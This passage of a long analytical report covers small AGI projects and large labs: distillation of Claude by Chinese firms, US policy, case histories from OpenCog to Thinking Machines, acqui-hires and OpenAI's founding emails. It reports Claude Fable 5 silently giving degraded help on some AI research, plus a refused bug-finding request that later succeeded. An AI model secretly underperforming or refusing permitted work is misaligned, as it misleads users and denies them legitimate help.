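Anthropic reports that in its own tests, distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sceptics, because a model can improve greatly in coding or tool use, where Claude was strong, with only a modest effect on its overall standing. The September figures are also many times larger than those available to Lambert and Epoch AI.

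According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could get by 90% to 99% in early results. This may provide a better test of how much distillation explains the Chinese companies' progress. If it explains much of it, and the companies find no substitute, they should start to fall further behind. Changes in the supply of chips would make the result harder to interpret, and distilling other American models might work almost as well.

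### Laws, sanctions and lawsuits

The US government has mostly discussed the problem. In April 2026 it promised to share information with the labs, help them develop good defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, which Uren found underwhelming. Reuters reported in June that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October it had still added no one to the list over distillation, as Zhou writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

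By July, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill that would use sanctions and export controls to punish foreign companies for model theft, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). The bill was apparently not yet law in November, when Hansen was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A second, bipartisan bill would have the federal standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

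The courts have played little part. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the first three companies when Lichtenberg wrote in February, and no court seems to have ruled on the accusations since. Huxiu explains that existing American law fits badly because prosecutors can hardly use the computer-fraud statute against people abroad, and a trade-secret claim would require a lab to prove that particular outputs gave a competitor particular abilities. Researchers who study distillation can't agree even roughly on which outputs give which abilities.

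The American labs have meanwhile begun to share information about distillers with one another. A research centre at Fudan University quotes Bloomberg as calling this a "rare collaboration". Similarly, in the experiment where players could choose their partners, those with the most to offer mostly helped each other.

### What small projects lose

Distillation should be most useful to people with very little compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter student model on 4 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, at the usual six per parameter per token. Under the assumptions used earlier for a frontier training run, the volunteers could do this on their eight rented chips in about 15 hours, for $230. Buying the 4 billion tokens of text from Claude Opus would cost far more, $100,000 at list price.

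They would also need permission, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its products to develop competing ones. This covers open-model developers in America and Europe as much as Chinese companies, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic reroutes “Fable 5” dev requests to a worse model, after backlash*. Lambert remembers that American academics and open-model builders used to worry a great deal about such terms, but that most had stopped by late 2024. He knew of no action against any of the smaller ones. Even an unenforced rule puts a university whose lawyers read contracts at a disadvantage to a group that ignores the terms.

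A project can stay within the rules by generating its own text if someone lends it the computing power. The Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours on a public supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits.

Since February, the labs' defences have affected ordinary use more. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds a small project would normally open. It may now ask customers for proof of identity when their activity looks suspicious, and it bans those who don't provide it. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Google also stopped showing Gemini's reasoning after early research on reasoning models had used it, and Lambert thinks the purpose was probably the same. Anthropic warns on a help page that one of the newer safeguards may force customers to adjust software that edits earlier parts of a conversation.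 The company also says its filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

These burdens are modest for most customers. A more serious case came in June 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 give less help with some AI research without telling users. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised within days. It explained that it had hidden the limits because hidden safeguards are harder to probe, which let it aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

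WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) describes the limits as a defence against distillation. Willison's account suggests a wider aim, since the policy covered help with developing frontier models and cited the danger of AI that improves itself. The wider aim is worse for a small AGI project, because the project could obey every rule about training data and still receive poor advice on its own experiments. If an experiment failed, the project would have no way of knowing whether the idea or the advice was at fault. The low percentages should not reassure such projects much, because organisations that build AI models are probably a large share of those affected, even though they are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers.

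When a refusal is visible, the user can at least try again. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) says that Fable refused a request for help finding bugs, then did it very well on the second attempt.

Customers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Uren writes that in June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that in effect kept everyone from using them, and that it lifted the controls at the end of the month. The controls would not have affected a project with its own copy of an open model.

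Open weights also offer a lawful way around the contract terms. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the neolab Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Inkling learned may have originally come from Claude.

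## Case histories of small AGI projects

The GCRI surveys counted small AGI projects but did not follow them over time, so they cannot show which ones stayed independent, ran out of money or joined a large company. The table compares seven cases. BigScience never aimed at AGI, but it was the biggest attempt to use volunteers and public computing to build the kind of model that large labs make.

| Project | Money | Technical bet | What it shared | Who gained | How it ended or stands |
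|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog and SingularityNET | Small grants, then $36 million from a token sale in 2017 | Several reasoning programs working on one store of knowledge | Code, since 2008 | Researchers, a robot maker | Independent, far behind the leading models |
| DeepMind | About £400 million from Google in 2014, then Google's budget | Deep learning plus trial and error | Papers, some code and data | Google, biologists | Part of Google |
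| EleutherAI | Borrowed and donated computing | The same kind of design as GPT-3 | Data, code, weights | Academics, start-ups, large labs | Non-profit institute since 2023 |
| BigScience | Computing grant worth about €3 million | The same kind of design, in 46 languages | Code, weights, some data | Academics | Released its model in 2022 |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | At least $7 billion | An undisclosed alternative to today's language models | Nothing in public | Too early to say | Independent, no product |
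| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in its first round | Models that customers can retrain | Weights, some research | Developers who adapt models, labs that hired its staff | Independent, raising more |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion in its first round | AI that runs research | Early results, with a few companies | Too early to say | Founded in August 2026 |

### OpenCog's different design

Ben Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind, ran out of money in 2001. Code from a later company, Novamente, became the basis of OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog stores knowledge as a network of labelled items, with a probability and a confidence level attached to the links between them, whereas a language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that mean little individually. One OpenCog program reasons with these probabilities, and another evolves small programs by trial and selection. A third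 allocates computing time among the items, because the number of possible inferences soon becomes unmanageable.

Suppose that 90% of the toys in a room are balls and 80% of balls roll (the figures are invented). To estimate how many of the toys roll, the reasoning program also needs a guess about the toys that aren't balls. If balls make up 10% of all objects and 20% of all objects roll, then rolling balls are 8% of all objects. The other 12% that roll must be among the 90% that aren't balls, so about 13% of objects that aren't balls roll. The program uses that rate as its guess, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 73%. A person can check every step, which is very hard to do with a neural network. But the program needs good facts and probabilities to start from, while a neural network can learn directly from raw text.

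OpenCog received small amounts of money from many sources, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Hong Kong government and the robot maker Hanson Robotics. Google paid students to work on the code in 2008 and 2009 through its Summer of Code programme. In 2017 Goertzel and others launched SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI programs can sell services to one another. Its crypto token sale raised $36 million in about a minute, an amount Anthropic now spends on compute in about eight hours.

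OpenCog's licence, the Affero General Public License, lets anyone use the code, but those who modify it and offer it as an online service must publish their changes. This is a legal defence against free-riding, but it also limits adoption. Google, one of the few companies that could have tested OpenCog's software on a large scale, forbids its staff to use code under this licence. PyTorch's licence lets companies keep their changes private, which made PyTorch much easier for them to adopt. According to a news report during the token sale, more than fifty companies were using OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. This may overstate how much they depended on it, because the project had a financial interest in appearing popular and a company can "use" software without relying on it much.

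Large labs may have gained more from the people around Goertzel than from his code. Shane Legg worked for him at Webmind, later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him as a book title, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

After 18 years, OpenCog has produced nothing that rivals a leading language model. The design may be wrong, or it may need far more computing power than anyone has given it, and a failure on this budget can't show which explanation is right.

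### What DeepMind got from Google

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London when few investors took AGI seriously. They combined deep learning with reinforcement learning and tested their programs on games. In December 2013 they presented a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image, beating earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. Google bought the company a month later for a reported £400 million.

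DeepMind's founders wanted computing power and freedom from fundraising, and the company's accounts suggest that they needed both. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, more than Google had paid for it, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Probably few investors in 2014 would have agreed to cover such losses for a company with almost no products, though some clearly would today.

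The founders also negotiated conditions, including an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never named the board's members. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google refused in 2021, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A small project can negotiate conditions when it sells itself, but it has little power to enforce them once it depends on the buyer for funding.

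DeepMind continued to share a lot of its work after the sale. It released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins for free, and biologists around the world use them. In 2025, however, current and former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In Gan's model, a delay that long gives the publisher a sizeable head start.

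### Volunteers and public computers

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020 but sold access to the model without releasing its weights. Volunteers on the chat service Discord formed a group called EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. They assembled the Pile, a training set of more than 800 gigabytes of text. Google lent them enough chips to train a model with 6 billion parameters, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied enough for one with 20 billion. The larger model came out in 2022 and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

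BigScience matched GPT-3's size with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The project's contributors came from 66 countries, according to Linåker and colleagues. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips of a French public supercomputer. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 366 billion tokens required about 4 × 10²³ operations. Kaplan's upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, 10²⁶ operations, is about 260 times larger. The public grant that was enough to train a model the size of the two-year-old GPT-3 in 2022 would therefore fall far short today.

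Large companies used the volunteers' work too. Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on Books3, a collection of pirated books included in the Pile. Authors later sued Meta over its use of pirated books. Leo Gao, who led the work on the Pile, joined OpenAI.

By 2025 companies were giving away better models than volunteers could train. Even OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. Volunteers had less reason to copy closed models, and EleutherAI, which has had a paid staff since 2023, has concentrated more on testing models and studying how they work. Linåker and colleagues also describe a newer project, Marin, which opens the whole process of building a model to outsiders from the first day. EleutherAI and BigScience gave more people control over an existing kind of model, which matters a great deal to a university that wants to study one. Neither project began with a new theory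 of intelligence, and their work doesn't add a second route to AGI.

### Three neolabs in late 2026

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks AI is returning to an age of research, partly because today's models generalise much less well than people do. SSI published no research in its first two years.

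*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes SSI as a company with no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia's investment, announced in July 2026, should let SSI multiply its compute tenfold within a year. "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer," Levy wrote. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. SSI has therefore replaced its dependence on a rival's chips with closer ties to Nvidia, the main supplier to the rest of the industry.

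SSI shares its research only with a partner that can supply chips. Nvidia (2026) says it invested after "rare access" to the company's closely guarded work, and the two will collaborate on Nvidia's future hardware. Press reports put the investment at $5 billion. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had already raised $7 billion by then and had 33 people listed on LinkedIn. Other reports imply that the $5 billion is included in a total of $7 billion to $8 billion, so the total raised is uncertain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave late August as the expected date for a first model, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

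Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took a more open approach with Thinking Machines. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, she named a culture of open science as one of three priorities when she announced the company in February 2025, and about 20 of its roughly 30 researchers came from OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's first model, which has 975 billion parameters and open weights. A successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that it scored 31 on an index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, against 13 for the earlier small version. That would make it the strongest open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights.

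Some of this work could be useful to people with very little money. In the company's own demonstration, Inkling 2 Small retrained a model with 4 billion parameters in just over four hours for $426, reducing the model's prediction error by about 15%. It wrote the tests, prepared the data and corrected its own mistakes. Companies choose their best examples for announcements, but a volunteer group could easily afford this price.

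Thinking Machines is also becoming large. Nvidia announced that it has invested in the company and agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of its newest systems, with delivery planned from early 2027. That is more than half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. In November Thinking Machines was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). Nvidia would provide about half of the round, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

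Discovery Loop is too new to judge. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports a staff of 43 and more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve the company's own models and software. Dean, a former chief scientist of Google, writes that his team is at least ten times as productive per person as others he has seen, "based on various metrics", but he does not name the metrics. The company has shown early results to a small group of companies. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that it has not disclosed its valuation or said much about what it will sell. Four senior researchers left Google for the company, but Alphabet invested in it and so kept a share in whatever they discover.

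### Buying, lending and hiring

Buying a small project, as Google did with DeepMind, is the simplest way to absorb it. The buyer gets the staff, technology and product, along with any debts and lawsuits, and may first need approval from competition authorities.

A cloud company can instead provide computing in return for shares. Suppose it gives a start-up $1 billion of cloud credit for shares worth the same amount, and the computing costs $600 million to supply (the figures are invented). If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the cloud company has bought the shares for $600 million. If another customer would have paid full price, as is likelier when chip rents are rising, it has saved nothing. Either way, the start-up gets computing without spending cash, but it can't use the credit with a cheaper supplier. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined such partnerships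 between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained shares and some rights of control or consultation, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' clouds.

Large labs can also hire the people they want without making a deal with the company. Meta approached more than a dozen Thinking Machines researchers in August 2025 and reportedly offered one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, a package worth $1.5 billion over several years, three-quarters of what the company had raised in its first round. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta that autumn. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that five employees left in one week in January 2026, four of them for OpenAI, and that three of the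 six co-founders had left by then. By May, Business Insider (2026) counted 13 departures from a founding team of 42. Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI.

These losses did less damage than one might expect. Thinking Machines hired replacements and released two generations of models. In November it sought a valuation of $40 billion, which was below the $50 billion The Decoder reported it was seeking in January but more than three times the $12 billion of its first round. Its revenue was running at over $100 million a year by September 2026, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). All three neolabs had themselves begun with people who left large labs, and OpenAI was partly winning back researchers whom Murati had hired from it. An unpaid group is in a weaker position because it cannot outbid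 a job offer or replace an expert who leaves.

### A licence instead of a purchase

In another kind of deal, a large company licenses a small one's technology, hires its leaders and leaves the rest in place. Google did this with Character.AI in August 2024. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI, which trained its own language models and let people talk to invented characters.

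Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and about 30 of its 130 people, including the two founders and some of the research team. If Google wanted only the people, it paid about $90 million for each. Investors who had put in $150 million the year before, at a $1 billion valuation, would have owned 15% of the company. The deal reportedly valued it at $2.5 billion, making their shares worth $375 million, two and a half times what they had paid.

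The remaining employees kept the company and its product, but Character.AI announced that it would make more use of other companies' language models. Although Google had not bought Character.AI, one fewer independent group was now fully committed to building its own models. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models.

In 2024 American competition law generally required companies to report a purchase worth more than $119.5 million before completing it, but a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers doesn't normally count as a purchase. The Justice Department reportedly began to examine the Character.AI deal, which took this form, in 2025.

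European authorities have looked more closely at a similar deal from March 2024, between Microsoft and Inflection, the start-up that Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's 70 or so staff. It reportedly paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that taking over a team with its know-how could count as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was not a strong competitor. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that it couldn't intervene because Inflection had done too little business in Germany. Seven EU member states had asked the European Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that states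 can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. The Commission then dropped the case.

The British authority also examined Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By March 2025 it had concluded that none of the four fell under its merger rules.

The Inflection rulings make it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny by calling a takeover a licence, but they offer little protection to small AGI projects. Most such projects have few customers, so an authority that looks mainly at current sales will rarely object when one disappears. Any loss to society would be in research the project might have done later, which market share does not measure.

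### Different ideas and the money to test them

The main argument for keeping small projects independent is that they try things the large labs don't. Suppose the large labs' approach has a 70% chance of leading to AGI, and 20 small projects each pursue a different idea with a 2% chance (the figures are invented). If the ideas succeed or fail independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one works when the large labs' approach fails, which raises the overall chance of AGI from 70% to 80%. If all 20 projects copied the large labs' design, they would add almost nothing. The same arithmetic applies to ideas for making AI safe, whether or not a higher chance of AGI is desirable.

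Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* makes the opposing case that even the smartest approach needs billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, and that promising start-ups without it may be absorbed by the giants. In the example, if only two of the 20 projects can afford a decisive test, the chance of a tested success falls from 33% to about 4%. Both arguments can be right, since small projects may supply the variety of ideas, but that variety is wasted unless someone with enough computing power is willing to test them.

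The cases give some support to the first argument. DeepMind pursued AGI when most companies ignored it. Yann LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leaders over the direction of research, and his start-up works on models that reason about the physical world. Flapping Airplanes, a neolab with a couple of dozen people, wants to train AI on much less data, and Rojas reports that it raised $1 billion in October 2026. One of its founders, Asher Spector, points out that getting 10% more out of every chip would be worth a great deal now that companies spend so much on chips. The large labs would benefit most from such a method, if they could learn it.

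Yet independent projects don't always pursue different ideas. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts transformer, like many of its competitors, and most early researchers at the company that built it came from a single large lab. BLOOM deliberately followed GPT-3. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines and Flapping Airplanes, which might encourage them to pursue ideas that suit its chips, though Nvidia would also gain if one of them found a new use for those chips. Large labs can also pursue unusual ideas, as Google did with the transformer, because they have enough researchers to let some of them try.

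Success also depends on the goal. A project can contribute a method or a tool on a small budget, but one that wants to build AGI itself apparently needs a rich owner, rich investors or a much cheaper way to do it. None of the seven projects has built a leading general model while staying small. DeepMind built one inside Google, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, did so by raising large sums, much of the money from Google and Amazon. EleutherAI and Jordan's group both stayed small, yet EleutherAI helped researchers everywhere to study language models, and Jordan's group invented an optimiser that trillion-parameter models now use.

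### The projects nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the projects that did very well or raised startling sums. Vicarious, like DeepMind, was founded in 2010 to build AGI, and it attracted some of the same investors. Its researchers used ideas from the brain to try to build systems that could learn from far less data than ordinary deep learning needs. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought it for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in, and some of its researchers moved to DeepMind. Vicarious achieved far less than DeepMind despite having an unusual idea and the same eventual owner, so DeepMind's success alone doesn't show that an unusual idea plus Google's money leads to great results.

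Joining a large company can also end a line of research. In 2016 Uber bought Geometric Intelligence, a start-up of about 15 people who were looking for alternatives to ordinary deep learning. The start-up's chief executive, Gary Marcus, left within months, and Uber closed the laboratory built around the team in 2020.

Large companies buy projects that already look promising, which makes the benefits of joining them look greater than they are. Google wanted DeepMind because DeepMind's program could already play Atari games, so some of DeepMind's later success would probably have come under another owner too. The neolabs' record makes staying independent look better than it is, because they are so young that most of the failures haven't happened yet.

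The GCRI lists offer a way around much of this bias, because Fitzgerald and colleagues drew up the second one in 2020, before anyone knew how most of the projects would turn out. A researcher could trace all 72 projects and record how many had closed, joined a large company or carried on alone, and what each had published by then, but nobody seems to have done this.

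## What large and small developers say about each other

OpenAI began as a small non-profit that distrusted a large lab. Now that it is large, smaller developers distrust it for similar reasons. Its founders' private emails became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, some from the court record and others from blog posts in which OpenAI defended itself.

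### Fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested that a non-profit should hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers as a start-up would. By February 2016 DeepMind was causing Musk "extreme mental stress", and he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails are evidence that OpenAI's founders feared such a philosophy, but not that DeepMind's leaders held it.

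The two sides also competed for staff. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. OpenAI was also recruiting from large companies. Two months later Greg Brockman was preparing an offer for Ian Goodfellow, whom he considered the best researcher at Google Brain, and trying to hire Andrew Tulloch from Facebook. Nine years after that, Facebook, by then renamed Meta, hired Tulloch away from Thinking Machines.

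According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk, one of its backers, asked the non-profit in early 2017 to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. Four of its people spent significant time on the work, and Musk then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI published this account four months before the verdict in its court case with Musk.

### Sharing as a way to recruit

OpenAI announced that it would spread AI technology as widely as possible. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract talented people. Three weeks later, an outsider warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing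 everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

The plan to share less was partly public. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, writing that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, if a technology looked dangerous. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. A careful outsider could therefore have known that the openness was conditional, but not how much it served to attract staff.

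The founders also changed their minds about who gained from their openness. In July 2017 Sutskever reported to Musk, apparently as good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms and credited it. Six months later Karpathy, by then at Tesla, warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "helping them out 'for free'", because Google could copy any advance and use it at scale.

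Karpathy's worry is a small project's version of the free-rider complaint, but it has little to do with lost income. In the models of sharing, a small project has little competitive reason to hide a general improvement, since the large lab stays far ahead either way. That reasoning fails if the project thinks the lab's victory would be a disaster. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, OpenAI's enmity towards Google was high, so every method OpenAI published had a downside for it, even if it sold nothing.

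### Billions or nothing

In November 2015 Musk advised OpenAI to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI's figures in The Irish Times' *OpenAI fires back at Musk allegations with trove of emails* (2024), it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, together roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

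Sutskever explained in 2017 why a small budget had become a bigger problem. More chips used to let a company run more experiments but not run any single experiment faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Once engineers learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, wanted 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. OpenAI expected AGI to take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Anthropic now spends nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in three months.

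Musk lost confidence first. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month. That December he put its chance of mattering at zero and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was right that OpenAI needed billions but wrong about the outcome, because it raised the money by giving up the purely nonprofit structure he had funded.

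The founders also distrusted one another. During talks in September 2017 about turning OpenAI into a company, Musk wanted control at first but said this would soon change. Brockman and Sutskever replied that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and should not create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same letter they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he had been a fool to provide "free funding for you to create a startup". The men used much the same language about each other as about Google, so unequal budgets can't be the only source of such suspicion.

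### From non-profit to public company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. Musk declined an offer of shares. In October 2022, when he saw OpenAI valued at $20 billion, he called the change "a bait and switch".

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the non-profit kept about 26% of the company, while Microsoft held 27%. The non-profit also keeps formal control, and California's attorney general attached safety conditions to the change. In June 2026 OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (O'Brien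 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Musk's lawsuit asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. It failed on 18 May 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* that, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Musk had three years to sue. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026).

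OpenAI had argued that Musk came to court with "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never reached that defence. The court also did not settle whether a donor may challenge such a restructuring at all. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

The court did not decide who betrayed whom, so readers have to judge from the documents, which reflect badly on both sides. Musk had suggested a standard company with a parallel non-profit in November 2015, before OpenAI launched. According to notes of a call in September 2017, he discussed moving from a non-profit to some kind of company that would be "essentially philanthropic". He later quoted the part about philanthropy in a court filing but left out the part about the company.

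In private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Brockman was worried about accepting Musk's conditions and then breaking them, and that he never accepted them. The surrounding lines partly support this, since he was working out what he could honestly say, but they also show that he wanted Musk out and would have preferred a for-profit company. In January 2018 he nevertheless told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit. The capped-profit company followed 14 months later.

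### A frontier open by permission

People outside the large labs now make the same complaint about them that OpenAI's founders once made about Google. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, objects that a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and which research they may do. He is a wealthy supporter of open research and wants others to help pay for it.

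Konwinski argues that universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI but can barely get access to the systems that companies built on them. The best-equipped labs are closed, and many of the most talented researchers have moved inside them. Anyone who wants to work at the frontier therefore needs permission from a few private companies, a situation he calls a "permissioned frontier". His main example is Anthropic's decision to give some AI developers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic reversed the decision, but Konwinski objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

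DeepMind's delayed papers and Anthropic's contract terms support parts of this complaint. But "permissioned" is too strong a word while the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

The courts have been little help to companies that lose staff. Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them. Konwinski, however, doesn't allege theft, and a lab can hire away a whole university department with lawful job offers.

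Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which grew quickly because Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others kept its basic rules open. The comparison is weaker on cost, because a network protocol is almost free to use once somebody has written it, while each new frontier model needs another expensive training run. Konwinski accepts this and calls for a "research commons" in which governments, donors and companies would pay for shared computing, models and staff. He doesn't expect it to match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money will lead its researchers to ideas the labs overlook.

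### More projects, more chances of disaster

Large developers and some safety researchers have a different worry, that small projects lack the staff to keep their systems secure and safe. A group of five volunteers is unlikely to employ a security expert or anyone who only does safety testing. Only a quarter of the projects in the GCRI survey of 2020 did dedicated work on safety. Most of the projects had little worth stealing, but that would change if a large lab gave one of them a copy of its best model, so a lab can have an honest reason to refuse to share it.

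Some researchers compare each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which most balls are safe and a few are catastrophic. If each finished system independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5% with one system, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. Five developers building one system each would have to cut their individual risk to about 1% to keep the combined risk at 5%.

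The calculation exaggerates the danger that small projects add, because it assumes that every project finishes and most small ones will not. In the earlier example, 20 small projects each have a 2% chance of reaching AGI by a different route. Suppose that one in five of the resulting systems would be dangerous (the figures are invented). Each project then has a 0.4% chance of building a dangerous system, and there is about an 8% chance that at least one of them will. The same 20 projects raise the overall chance of reaching AGI from 70% to 80%. Whether that increase justifies the added danger depends on how much safer the projects could become, and on whether another developer's safe system could contain a dangerous one.

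In a January 2016 email, Sutskever described the danger of openness differently. He imagined someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware using published science to build an unsafe AI. Only someone very rich could afford that hardware, so by his reasoning a small project might add to the danger mainly through what it publishes.

### Watching one another

If independent projects are dangerous, governments could merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which all Western projects become one. That project would have no Western rivals to race against, though its internal teams might still compete, and China might speed up in response. Thieves would have fewer targets, but each would be worth more effort. Some risks also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect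 than several smaller ones.

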